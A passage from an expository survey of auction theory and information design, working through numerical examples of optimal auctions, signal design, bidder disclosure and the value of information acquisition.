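where f is the density of F. The fraction is the cost of the information rents. If the seller sells more often to bidders with value v, every bidder with a higher value could copy them, so the seller must leave all of those bidders a larger gain. The virtual value is what remains for the seller. In an optimal auction, the bidder with the highest virtual value wins, provided that it is positive. For uniform values it equals 2v − 1, which is positive above 1/2. (If virtual values do not rise with v, the rule needs an adjustment.)

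With a reserve of 1/2, three things can happen (own calculation):

| Values above 1/2 | Probability | Average price | Winner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| none | 1/4 | unsold | – |

Revenue is 5/12 and bidder surplus is 1/6. The total is 7/12, which is 1/12 below W, because a quarter of the time the seller keeps an object worth 1/3 on average to the bidder with the higher value. An efficient outcome with the same revenue leaves the bidders a surplus of 1/4. The threshold rule with t = 0.5 achieves that split, as does charging each bidder an entry fee of 1/24 before they learn their values, so a seller who can use either method doesn't need to keep the object to earn 5/12.

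### Bidders who start with an estimate

Real bidders usually fall between these two cases. They know something about their values from the start, and the seller can help them learn the rest. Eső and Szentes give the example of a buyer who knows a car's make, model, age and mileage but not its colour. The seller can reveal the colour without knowing how much the buyer cares about it.

A single entry fee can no longer capture all of the bidders' gains while keeping everyone in the auction. Suppose that each of our two bidders knows from the start whether her value is above 1/2. A bidder below 1/2 expects to gain only 1/24 from the full-information auction, while one above 1/2 expects to gain 7/24. A fee that everyone will pay therefore cannot exceed 1/24, which limits total revenue to 5/12. If the seller instead sets the fee at 5/12, only bidders with values above 1/2 enter. Each entrant has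 no competitor half the time, so her expected gain before the fee is also 5/12. Revenue rises to 7/12 and the bidders' expected net gain is zero, but the allocation is inefficient because the object goes unsold a quarter of the time (own calculation).

Here a bidder can have only two possible estimates, and the seller removes all rents by turning away the pessimistic bidders. Eső and Szentes study a continuous range of estimates, where some rent remains. To identify that rent, they separate what a bidder already knows from what is new to her. The new part is her actual value's percentile in the distribution she expected given her estimate. This percentile is uniformly distributed whatever her estimate, so it is independent of what she already knew.

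Their main result is that, under certain conditions, the seller should release all the new information and can earn as much as if she observed it herself. The bidders keep a rent only on their initial estimates. In the simplest case, the new information raises or lowers a bidder's estimate by an independent amount. Her expected gain then rises with her initial estimate at a rate equal to her chance of winning, just as it rises with her value in Myerson's analysis.

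This model connects the two earlier cases. If the bidders know nothing at first, the seller can take all the surplus with an entry fee, leaving them no rent. If the seller has no further information to release, the problem is Myerson's optimal auction problem.

Eső and Szentes also describe a mechanism, the handicap auction, that achieves this result when the news is additive. Each bidder first chooses a premium from a menu, where smaller premiums cost more. The seller then releases the news and runs a second-price auction in which the winner pays her premium plus the second-highest bid, or only her premium if no other bid is positive. Each bidder therefore does best to bid her value minus her premium.

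If estimates are uniform on [0,1], a bidder with estimate e chooses a premium of 1 − e. Suppose that the news changes the first bidder's value from 0.8 to 0.7 and the second bidder's from 0.5 to 0.8 (own calculation):

| | Estimate | Value | Premium | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bidder 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Bidder 1 wins and pays 0.5 on top of what she already paid for her premium, although bidder 2 values the object more. The seller favours bidders with high estimates to give them a reason to buy the expensive small premiums.

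With a single buyer, the menu is a set of options to buy. In an example from Eső and Szentes, the most pessimistic buyer pays about 0.31 for the right to buy at a price of 1, while the most optimistic pays about 0.81 for the right to take the object at no further charge. As the number of bidders grows, each bidder expects to gain less from learning their value, and the menu becomes cheaper.

Ganuza found that a seller may want to withhold information. Eső and Szentes attribute the difference from their own result to timing and to Ganuza's fixed auction format. In Ganuza's model, the seller must inform the bidders before they act, so she cannot charge for what they are about to learn.

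### Designing information and rules together

*Information structures in optimal auctions* (Bergemann and Pesendorfer, 2007) also lets the seller design both the information and the auction. The bidders know nothing at first, but the seller has to inform them before proposing the auction, so she cannot charge them before they are informed. Eső and Szentes point out that she also cannot commit to the auction rules when she chooses the information.

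In this setting the seller limits what the bidders learn. Bergemann and Pesendorfer show that the seller does best by dividing each bidder's possible values into a finite number of ranges and telling her only which range contains her value. The ranges differ between bidders, even when the bidders are otherwise alike. The seller can then sell through a sequence of exclusive take-it-or-leave-it offers.

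A simple policy of this kind does well in the running example. The seller tells bidder 1 whether her value is above 1/2 and tells bidder 2 nothing. She first offers the object to bidder 1 for 3/4, which is what it is worth on average to a bidder with a value above 1/2. If bidder 1 refuses, the seller offers it to bidder 2 for 1/2. Both offers are just acceptable, so revenue is

1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8,

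and the bidders get nothing (own calculation). In a plain second-price auction, signals that depend only on each bidder's own value can raise at most 1/2. The policy still falls short of W by 1/24, because bidder 1 gets the object when the values are 0.6 and 0.9.

If every bidder's value is either 0 or 1, the seller can capture the full surplus by revealing the values and setting a price of 1. The object then sells whenever at least one bidder values it at 1, and the buyer pays exactly that value. *Information Design in Optimal Auctions* (Chen and Yang, 2022) describes this as a special case of the full-extraction result in *Information disclosure and full surplus extraction in mechanism design* (Krähmer, 2020).

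With uniform values, the seller can extract the full surplus by sending scrambled signals (own calculation). For each bidder, the seller secretly draws a random number θ, uniform on [0,1]. The bidder sees her value v plus θ, minus 1 if the sum exceeds 1. She learns nothing about v from this number, because every value is equally consistent with it. But if she reports the number, the seller can use θ to recover v. The seller promises in advance to sell to the bidder with the higher recovered value at a price of 2/3.

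If both bidders report honestly, each wins half the time and pays 2/3, the object's average value to her when she wins. A bidder who misreports still wins half the time, but the recovered value is wrong. The object is then worth less than 2/3 to her on average when she wins, so she loses money.

The outcome is efficient, and revenue is W. Each signal depends only on the recipient's own value and separate noise. In a plain second-price auction, such signals could not make the outcome efficient while keeping values hidden. They can here because the seller combines the reports with the secret numbers and so learns more than the bidders know. The scheme would fail if a bidder found out her θ.

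### When someone else informs the bidders

So far the seller has controlled the information, but in online advertising one company may advise the advertisers while another runs the auction. In *Bidder-Optimal Information Structures in Auctions*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2024) ask what the first company should tell the bidders to maximise their surplus if it expects the auctioneer to respond with a revenue-maximising auction. They consider only symmetric, independent signals, each about the recipient's own value.

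If the bidders learned their values exactly, the auctioneer would set Myerson's reserve price. By keeping them partly uninformed, their adviser can make a high reserve unprofitable. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris show that, under a mild condition on F, the best information treats up to three ranges of values differently:

- Bidders with the lowest values may learn them exactly, and the auctioneer then excludes them with a reserve price.
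- Bidders in the middle receive noisy signals whose distribution has a Pareto shape, possibly shifted.
- Bidders with the highest values learn them exactly.

Under the Pareto shape, the auctioneer has no reason to raise the reserve. In the unshifted form, demand is inversely proportional to price, so every reserve in the middle range is equally profitable. The auctioneer can use a second-price auction, with a reserve price if necessary.

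For two uniform bidders, the lowest range is empty. Values above about 0.715 are revealed, and all other bidders receive signals between 0.204 and 0.715 that equal their expected values. If the auctioneer faced just one of these bidders, a price of 0.204 would always lead to a sale, while a price of 0.5 would do so with probability 0.407. Both would earn about 0.204. The results compare as follows (own calculation):

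| Information and auction | Revenue | Bidder surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| full information, no reserve | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| full information, best reserve | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.583 |
| bidder-optimal information, optimal auction | 0.357 | 0.286 | 0.643 |

With the noisy signals, bidders regain most of the surplus they lost to the reserve price. The object always sells, but not always to the bidder with the highest value, because bidders with values below 0.715 do not know their exact values.

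With two bidders, the noise only serves to keep the reserve price down. If the auctioneer had to sell, full information would be best for the two bidders, as it was among own-value signals in a plain second-price auction. With more bidders, the noise also weakens competition among those with low values. When there are enough bidders, this second effect alone determines where the noisy range ends. The cutoff quantile then depends on the number of bidders but not on F, and the auctioneer excludes nobody. Exclusion can occur only with an intermediate number of bidders, when preventing it completely would require too much noise.

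Chen and Yang solve the same problem for values of 0 or 1. The best signals again follow a Pareto shape, cut off at 1, sometimes with an added probability that the signal is 0. When two bidders each have a value of 1 with probability 1/2, that added probability is about 0.06. Bidder surplus is then about 0.32 and revenue about 0.35 (own calculation). Fully informed bidders would get no surplus, because the seller would charge 1.

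The entire loss of about 0.08 in this outcome comes from selling to the wrong bidder (own calculation), since the bidder with the highest signal may have a value of 0 while a rival has a value of 1. Chen and Yang identify this inefficiency and a second one, that the seller keeps the object when every signal is 0. Keeping it wastes nothing, however, because a signal of 0 is accurate only if the value is certainly 0.

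With several bidders, the signals that are best for the bidders differ from those that are worst for the seller. More informative signals may raise revenue but raise total surplus even more, so the bidders can gain from information that also helps the seller. Roesler and Szentes showed in 2017 that with a single buyer, the same signals are best for the buyer and worst for the seller.

Adding bidders can reduce the bidders' total surplus. In the running example, a lone bidder with the same signals would always buy at 0.204 and gain 0.296 on average, slightly more than two bidders get together (own calculation). In Chen and Yang's example with equally likely values of 0 and 1, bidder surplus rises when a second bidder joins and falls with each additional bidder. As the number of bidders grows without limit, the best symmetric signals reveal almost nothing, and bidder surplus goes to zero.

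Both papers find that treating bidders differently can leave them better off as a group. When there are many bidders, their adviser can tell one of them something useful and tell the others nothing. The others then compete less effectively, and the informed bidder keeps a gain that does not vanish as the number of bidders grows. The average gain per bidder, however, becomes negligible.

### Bidders who reveal information to the seller

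*Competitive Information Disclosure to an Auctioneer* (Terstiege and Wasser, 2022) instead studies how much bidders want the seller to know about their values. Each bidder will know her value when she bids, but before learning it, she commits to a rule for disclosing information about it. The seller sees what the bidders disclose and then chooses the auction that maximises revenue.

A bidder may want to disclose some information about her value because the seller might otherwise refuse to sell to her. Suppose that a lone bidder's value is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Without disclosure, the seller charges 3 and the bidder gains nothing. Now suppose she commits to revealing her value half the time when it is 3, and to sending the same vague message in all other cases. After the vague message, her value is 1 with probability 2/3. The seller then earns 1 on average from a price of either 1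 or 3, and can be expected to charge 1. The bidder's surplus rises from 0 to 1/2, while revenue stays at 3/2 (own calculation). Bergemann, Brooks and Morris showed in 2015 that a single buyer can always arrange disclosure so that she receives all the additional surplus.

Competition changes this result. If two bidders both use this rule, a bidder with a value of 1 who sends the vague message has a virtual value of 0, so the seller doesn't care whether she buys. If one bidder reveals a value of 3 slightly more often, say 52% of the time, her virtual value when she has a value of 1 and sends the vague message rises to 0.04. When both bidders have a value of 1 and send the vague message, the seller then strictly prefers to sell to her (own calculation). She gives up very little by disclosing slightly more, and she wins every such tie, so each bidder wants to disclose more than the other.

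Terstiege and Wasser show that this game has an equilibrium and that the object is always sold in every equilibrium. Disclosure strictly raises revenue if the seller might otherwise have kept the object. Revenue is the same whether the bidders disclose information to everyone or only to the seller.

The outcome can still be inefficient, because a bidder with a lower value may disclose more and win. Bidders may also compete so hard to make themselves attractive to the seller that they all end up worse off than if nobody had disclosed anything.

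These results depend on the bidders committing to their disclosure rules before they know their values. A bidder who already knew her value was 3 would always prefer to send the vague message. Terstiege and Wasser consider commitment plausible for bidders who often bid in similar auctions and want to maintain a reputation.

### Why disclosure sometimes makes no difference

Skreta (2008), in *On the Informed Seller Problem*, finds that disclosure has no effect on revenue under independent private values if the seller then chooses an optimal auction. The seller in that paper has a different kind of information than in most of the results above, so the finding does not contradict them.

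In Skreta's model, every bidder knows her own value. The seller has a signal about each bidder, perhaps from preliminary bids, and each bidder knows the seller's signal about her. The seller can disclose to a bidder only information about that bidder's rivals. With private values, this information can change the bidder's beliefs about her competition but not about her own value.

Skreta's example has two bidders with uniform values, and the seller knows whether each value is above or below 1/2. If both are below, the best reserve is 1/4. If both are above, the seller always sells, and the price is at least 1/2. If one is above and one is below, the seller favours the bidder with the lower value, who wins if her value is above 1/4 and less than 1/4 below her rival's. Average revenue is 23/48, or about 0.479, compared with 0.417 for a seller who knows only F (own calculation). Telling each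 bidder what the seller knows about the other would not raise revenue further.

Skreta gives two reasons why side bets like those of Cremer and McLean do not work here, even though private disclosures can make the bidders' beliefs differ. First, bidders with many different values hold the same beliefs about their rivals, so a bet on the rivals cannot separate those bidders. Second, everyone starts with the same prior and uses Bayes' rule, so a bet that favours the seller on average must cost the bidders on average, and they will refuse it.

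The optimal auction is also unaffected because, as in the second-price auction, honest reporting is a dominant strategy whatever a bidder believes about her rivals.

The same disclosure can matter if the seller must use a first-price auction. Without disclosure, the outcome is efficient, as shown earlier. Skreta shows that if the seller announces that one value is below 1/2 and the other above, the bidder with the higher value bids at least 0.26, so a rival with a value below 0.26 cannot win. The two bidders also follow different bidding rules, and the one with the lower value sometimes wins.

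## What is information worth to the seller and to the buyers?

"The value of information" can refer to three different amounts in these auctions:

- the seller's gain from controlling what the bidders learn
- the bidders' joint gain when everyone's information changes
- one bidder's gain from secretly learning more while the others bid as before

The results so far mostly concern the seller's gain and the bidders' joint gain. The gain a single bidder could make alone also matters, because a designed outcome may not last if bidders can profit from investigating for themselves.

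### How much moves between the two sides

The seller earns the expected second-highest value under full information and the expected highest value under full extraction. Moving from the first to the second transfers the expected gap between these values from the bidders to the seller. Total welfare does not change, because the same bidder gets the object in both cases. With uniform values, the transfer is 1/(N+1), or a share 1/N of W. Control over information is therefore worth half of W with two bidders and a tenth with ten.

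With two uniform bidders, moving from no information to full information raises bidder surplus from 0 to 1/3, the same increase as moving from extraction to full information. But the seller loses only 1/6 instead of 1/3, because the other 1/6 of the bidders' gain comes from a better allocation (own calculation).

How fast the transfer shrinks with N depends on the upper tail of F. When the second-highest value is u, the winner's average rent is m(u) − u, where m(u) is the average of values above u. The transfer is the average of this rent. For uniform values this is (1 − u)/2, which vanishes as competition pushes u towards 1. For exponential values it is constant. If values follow a Pareto distribution in which a value exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x above 1, then m(u) = 2u, and the highest value is on average twice the second-highest however many bidders there are. As a share of W,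 the transfer is (own calculation):

| Bidders | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 19% | 50% |

Control over information thus stays valuable in a crowded auction if a few bidders may have values far above everyone else's.

### One bidder's gain from learning her value

Suppose first that the rivals' bids are unrelated to a bidder's own value, as they are with own-value signals. If Q(x) is the probability that all her rivals bid below x, Myerson's formula gives a bidder who knows her value v an expected gain of

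Φ(v) = ∫₀ᵛ Q(x) dx.

A bidder who knows only her average value bids that and expects to gain Φ(average value). Tian writes the benefit of learning her value as the average of Φ(v) minus Φ(average value). This is never negative, because Φ gets steeper as v rises. The benefit depends on how uncertain the bidder is as well as on her bid. A bidder who knows that her value is exactly 1/2 and one who knows only that it is uniform on [0,1] both bid 1/2, but only the second has anything to learn.

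For two uniform bidders who start out uninformed, the results are as follows (own calculation):

| Informed bidders | Welfare | Revenue | Bidder surplus | Gain to the next bidder who learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| one | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/24 |
| both | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |

Each learner's gain equals the increase in welfare because the winner pays her rival's expected value, which is the welfare lost by not giving the rival the object. If learning costs 0.1, only one of the two bidders learns, which is efficient. The seller loses each time a bidder learns, because learning spreads the bids apart.

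*Information Acquisition in Interdependent Value Auctions* (Bergemann, Shi and Välimäki, 2008) credits this agreement between private and social incentives to Stegeman (1996). The agreement fails when one bidder's information also affects what the object is worth to others. Bergemann and Välimäki (2002) found that if this dependence is positive, a bidder has too strong an incentive to learn, holding the others' decisions fixed. The 2008 paper extends the comparison to equilibrium in a model where a bidder's value is her own type plus a fraction α of every other bidder's type.

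In that model, the gap between two bidders' values is only 1 − α times the gap between their types, but the auction winner earns the whole gap between types. With α = 1/2 and types uniform on [0,1], the first of two bidders to learn gains 1/8, while welfare rises by 1/16. If learning costs 0.1, she would still do it, and society would lose 0.0375 on net (own calculation). More bidders become informed in equilibrium than a planner would choose, although each additional informed bidder makes learning less attractive to the rest.

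Bidders may also differ in their marginal cost of acquiring information. Li and Tian (2008), in *Equilibria in Second Price Auctions with Information Acquisition*, show that those with lower marginal costs acquire more.

### Secret learning under the extraction signals

The extraction signals leave each bidder with an expected gain of zero. Suppose one of the two uniform bidders secretly learns her value v and bids it, while the other keeps bidding her own signal.

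If the first bidder has the higher value, her rival's signal s is uniform between 1/2 and (1 + v)/2. She wins when s is below v and gains v − s. For v above 1/2, this is worth on average

(2/v) ∫ from 1/2 to v of (v − s) ds = (v − 1/2)²/v.

She has the higher value with probability v, which cancels the v in the denominator. Averaging over her possible values gives

∫ from 1/2 to 1 of (v − 1/2)² dv = 1/24.

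When she has the lower value, bidding v cannot lose her money, so her total gain is at least 1/24, or about 0.042. In the version from Liu and colleagues, she occasionally wins at a price below v even when she has the lower value, and the total is about 0.043. In the shortcut version, which replaces the highest value with a fresh draw, her rival's signal always exceeds v when she has the lower value, so the gain is exactly 1/24 (own calculation).

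An uninformed winner overpays half the time. A bidder who knows her value gains by avoiding those purchases while still making the good ones.

Her learning costs the seller far more than it earns her. Under the shortcut signals, the effects of one bidder's secret learning are (own calculation):

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Bidder who learns | +1/24 |
| Rival | +1/8 |
| Seller | −5/24 |
| Welfare | −1/24 |

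The rival gains because the informed bidder now bids only her value, so the rival pays much less when the rival's value is higher. Welfare falls because the rival bids more than the object is worth to the rival. For example, an informed bidder with a value of 0.6 refuses to pay 0.7, even if the rival who then gets the object values it at only 0.4. Values start out private in this model, but Liu and colleagues point out that they become interdependent once the signals arrive. The result that private and social incentives to learn agree therefore does not carry over. A bidder would pay up to 1/24 for information that makes the bidders and seller together worse off.

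### What knowing the rivals' values is worth

Once a bidder knows her own value, learning her rivals' values is worth nothing in a second-price auction, because bidding her value is weakly dominant.

In a first-price auction, knowing her rival's value helps a bidder because she can then bid just enough to win. Suppose two bidders have values drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and each bids half her value. If their values are 0.8 and 0.5, the first normally wins and pays 0.4. If she has secretly learned the other's value, she can win by bidding just over 0.25. She can also win some sales in which her rival values the object more. With a value of 0.4 against a rival's 0.6, for example, she can win by bidding just over 0.3. On average, the information raises her gain by 1/8, from 1/6 to 7/24, and lowers welfare by 1/24 (own calculation).

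First-price and second-price auctions give bidders the same incentive to learn their own values under independent private values, another result of Stegeman's. Persico (2000), in *Information Acquisition in Auctions*, shows that these incentives differ when values are affiliated, meaning roughly that high values tend to occur together. Bidders then have more reason to learn in a first-price auction, because their payoff there is more sensitive to risk. Tian (2026), in *A General Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design*, constructs a case with interdependent values where bidders' learning makes the first-price auction raise more revenue than the second-price auction, reversing the classic ranking for fixed information.

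Rivals' values can also matter in a second-price auction when a bidder does not yet know her own. Suppose her value is uniform on [0, 1] and she has one rival. If the rival will bid 0.9, learning her own value is worth only 0.005, because she would rarely want to win. It is worth 0.125 against a bid of 0.5. If learning her value costs 0.05, she would want to know the rival's bid before deciding whether to pay (own calculation).

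Pernoud and Gleyze (2023) model this motive in *How Competition Shapes Information in Auctions*. Bidders first assess their toughest competitor and investigate their own values only if they have a fair chance of winning. Even as learning costs become negligible, they never become fully informed. Losers often know their values only roughly, so their bids cluster around an average. With three or more bidders, this lowers the highest losing bid and keeps revenue below the full-information level. With two bidders, there is only one losing bid, and replacing it with an average does not change its mean.

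Pernoud and Gleyze suggest that this may have happened in the US spectrum auction of 1994–95. Pacific Telesis already operated in California, and other bidders expected it to win the Los Angeles licence. That licence sold for $26 per resident, while the less profitable Chicago licence sold for $31. A seller can respond by admitting a random subset of bidders, so that nobody can be sure the strongest rival will take part. In the model, once there are enough bidders, an optimal reserve price is worth more to the seller than an extra bidder. This is the opposite of a well-known result for bidders who know their values.

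These bidders do not reach the full-information outcome on their own. Their information is also not independent, because what each bidder knows about her own value depends on what she found out about the others. A seller who wants the full-information outcome would have to tell bidders their values instead of leaving them to investigate.

### Which outcomes withstand learning?

For the running example, we can compare how tempting each design makes it for one bidder to learn her value, given that her rival does not expect it (own calculation):

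| Information | Revenue | Gain from secret learning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| extraction, all signals close to 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.056 |
| extraction, signals from 1/2 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.042–0.043 |
| rank signals, bids of (1 + s)/3 | 0.444 | 0.032 |
| threshold rule, t = 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.020 |
| threshold rule, t = 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.007 |
| full information | 0.333 | 0 |
| signals that tell the winner the loser's value | 0.096 | 0 |

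The threshold rows assume a very short low interval. A bidder has something to learn only if her value is below t, and learning it helps her only if her rival's value is also below t. Her rival then bids about 2t/3, so her expected gain from learning, before she sees her signal, is t³/18. The seller's extra revenue over full information is t²/3, which shrinks more slowly than the bidder's gain as t falls. At t = 0.5, the extra revenue is a quarter of what it is under full extraction, and the bidder's expected gain from learning is an eighth.

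Silence does worst. It raises the same revenue as the threshold rule with t = 0.707, but a bidder gains over six times as much by investigating. Telling bidders nothing is therefore a poor policy when they can investigate for themselves, even ignoring the misallocation it causes.

A strict equilibrium doesn't stop bidders from learning their values, because strictness only means that a bidder with a given signal has one best bid. The gains in the table are averages over signals, and some bidders can gain more. Under extraction with signals from 1/2 to 1, a bidder whose signal is close to 1 is almost certain to win and could gain about 1/16 by learning her value before she bids. If bidders can decide whether to learn their values after seeing their signals, the cost of learning must exceed about 1/16 to deter all of them.

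When the seller sets the price, a small cost of learning can leave both buyer and seller worse off than if the buyer already knew her value. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) studies one buyer who can purchase any signal about her value, and a seller who sets a price without seeing what she learned. If the buyer knows her value and it is uniform on [0,1], the seller charges 0.5, the buyer gains 0.125 and the seller earns 0.25. If she must pay to learn her value, then as the cost approaches zero, the price approaches about 0.715, the buyer's gain approaches slightly more than 0.04 and the seller's earnings approach about 0.2.

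The buyer must have an incentive to pay for information. If she could predict the price, she would buy only a signal telling her whether to accept it. The seller would then charge her expected value after either the unfavorable or the favorable answer. At the lower price she would always buy, and at the higher price she would gain nothing, so the signal would not be worth its cost in either case. The price must therefore be uncertain in equilibrium, which requires the seller to be indifferent among many prices. The buyer's estimates of her value then follow a Pareto-shaped distribution, and she ignores much of what she could learn at little cost.

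An adviser would choose the same signals for a lone buyer, who gains 0.296 from them if the seller picks the lowest profitable price instead of 0.715. Ravid and colleagues conclude that having information can be much better than cheap access to it. Their mechanism depends on the seller setting a price, so it doesn't apply to a second-price auction without a reserve.

### What if the seller knows less, or cheats?

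Only a seller who knows every value can extract the full surplus exactly, but a seller can come close with much less information. If she can only guess which of two bidders with uniform values has the higher one, and guesses wrong with probability ε whatever the values are, she can still send rank signals. The object is then worth 2/3 − ε/3 on average to the winner, and revenue comes close to that amount if all the signals lie just below it. An error rate of 10% lowers revenue from 0.667 to about 0.633. When ε reaches 1/2, the signals are useless and the seller earns 1/2, the same as if she sent none (own calculation). The bidders must know the error rate, since those who thought it was zero would overpay.

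Commitment is harder to do without. A seller who had promised independent signals, uniform on [1/2, 1], could secretly draw one number and send it to both bidders, adding a tiny amount for the one with the higher value. Each bidder's signals would look exactly as promised, but revenue would rise from 2/3 to about 3/4, and winners would overpay by 1/12 on average. The bidders could detect the fraud only from the results. Winners would always pay just under their own bids, and a bidder would win half the time whatever her signal, whereas with honest signals she would almost certainly win after a signal close to 1 (own calculation). Regular bidders on an advertising platform might notice this, but someone who bids once would find out too late, if at all.

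### What if bidders already know something?

What bidders know at the outset limits how much revenue the seller can extract. Suppose each of the two uniform bidders starts out knowing whether her value is above 1/2. A bidder with a high value can bid just over 1/2. Half the time her rival has a low value and cannot bid above 1/2, so the high bidder wins an object worth 3/4 on average and pays at most 1/2. She can therefore secure an expected gain of 1/8 whatever signals the seller sends. Since each bidder has a high value half the time, the two together keep at least 1/8 on average, and revenue cannot exceed 13/24, or about 0.542.

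The seller can earn 11/24, about 0.458, by using one set of extraction signals for values below 1/2 and another for values above it, each with a very short interval (own calculation). This is still well above the 1/3 the seller earns under full information.

Sellers of companies face bidders of this sort and can control some of the bidders' research by deciding who sees the data room and meets the management. *Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning* (Ozbek, 2026) models bidders who privately know both their initial odds of a high value and their cost of learning more. The seller assigns each bidder an investigation and also chooses the auction rules. Bidders earn rents from their private knowledge of their costs, so a revenue-maximising seller treats learning as more costly than it is. If the cost parameter is uniform on [0,1], she treats it as twice its actual value (own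 calculation). Efficient allocation may also fail to maximise revenue, because distorting the allocation can reduce the rents that induce bidders to report their initial odds truthfully. The model still assumes that the seller can commit fully and that bidders can do no research beyond what she assigns.

### What if bidders dislike risk?

Risk aversion changes nothing in a second-price auction under full information, because a bidder who knows her value faces no risk of overpaying. Under the extraction signals, winning is a fair gamble on the object's value. Exact extraction fails because a bidder who is even slightly risk-averse would rather lose than take that gamble.

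But the seller's loss can be modest. If bidders' utility from a gain of x is 1 − e⁻ˣ, an object whose value is the higher of two uniform draws is worth as much to them as a sure payment of about 0.638. Rank signals clustered just below that amount still produce an efficient equilibrium, with revenue close to 0.638 instead of 0.667 (own calculation).

In the classic model of a first-price auction with private values, risk aversion leads bidders to bid more because a higher bid works like insurance against losing. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026) observe that this result holds in some extensions of the model but not others, so it gives no general rule for whether risk aversion raises or lowers bids.

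### Will bidders play the intended equilibrium?

Pernoud and Gleyze note that second-price auctions have many unappealing equilibria, and even more when bidders choose their information. They keep only the equilibria in which each bidder's strategy stays optimal when her rivals occasionally bid at random, regardless of what they know.

The extraction equilibrium fails this test (own calculation). A bidder with signal x gains nothing from any bid up to x against a rival who follows the equilibrium, so her best bid depends on the rare random bids. Against those, her best bid is her expected value, which is x − 1/4 in the running example.

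There is another efficient equilibrium in which both bidders bid x − 1/4, and it passes the test. The winner pays s − 1/4 for an object worth s on average, where s is the lower signal. To win, the loser would have to pay more than s − 1/4 for an object worth s/2 to her, and she would lose money because s is at least 1/2. Revenue is 5/12 and bidder surplus is 1/4.

So the last quarter of a unit of revenue depends on bidders offering more than they expect the object to be worth. If they bid their expected values instead, the seller still earns more than the 1/3 she gets under full information, but slightly less than the 4/9 she would earn with the rank signals. With those signals, bids of (1 + s)/3 are also expected values, and they pass the same test.
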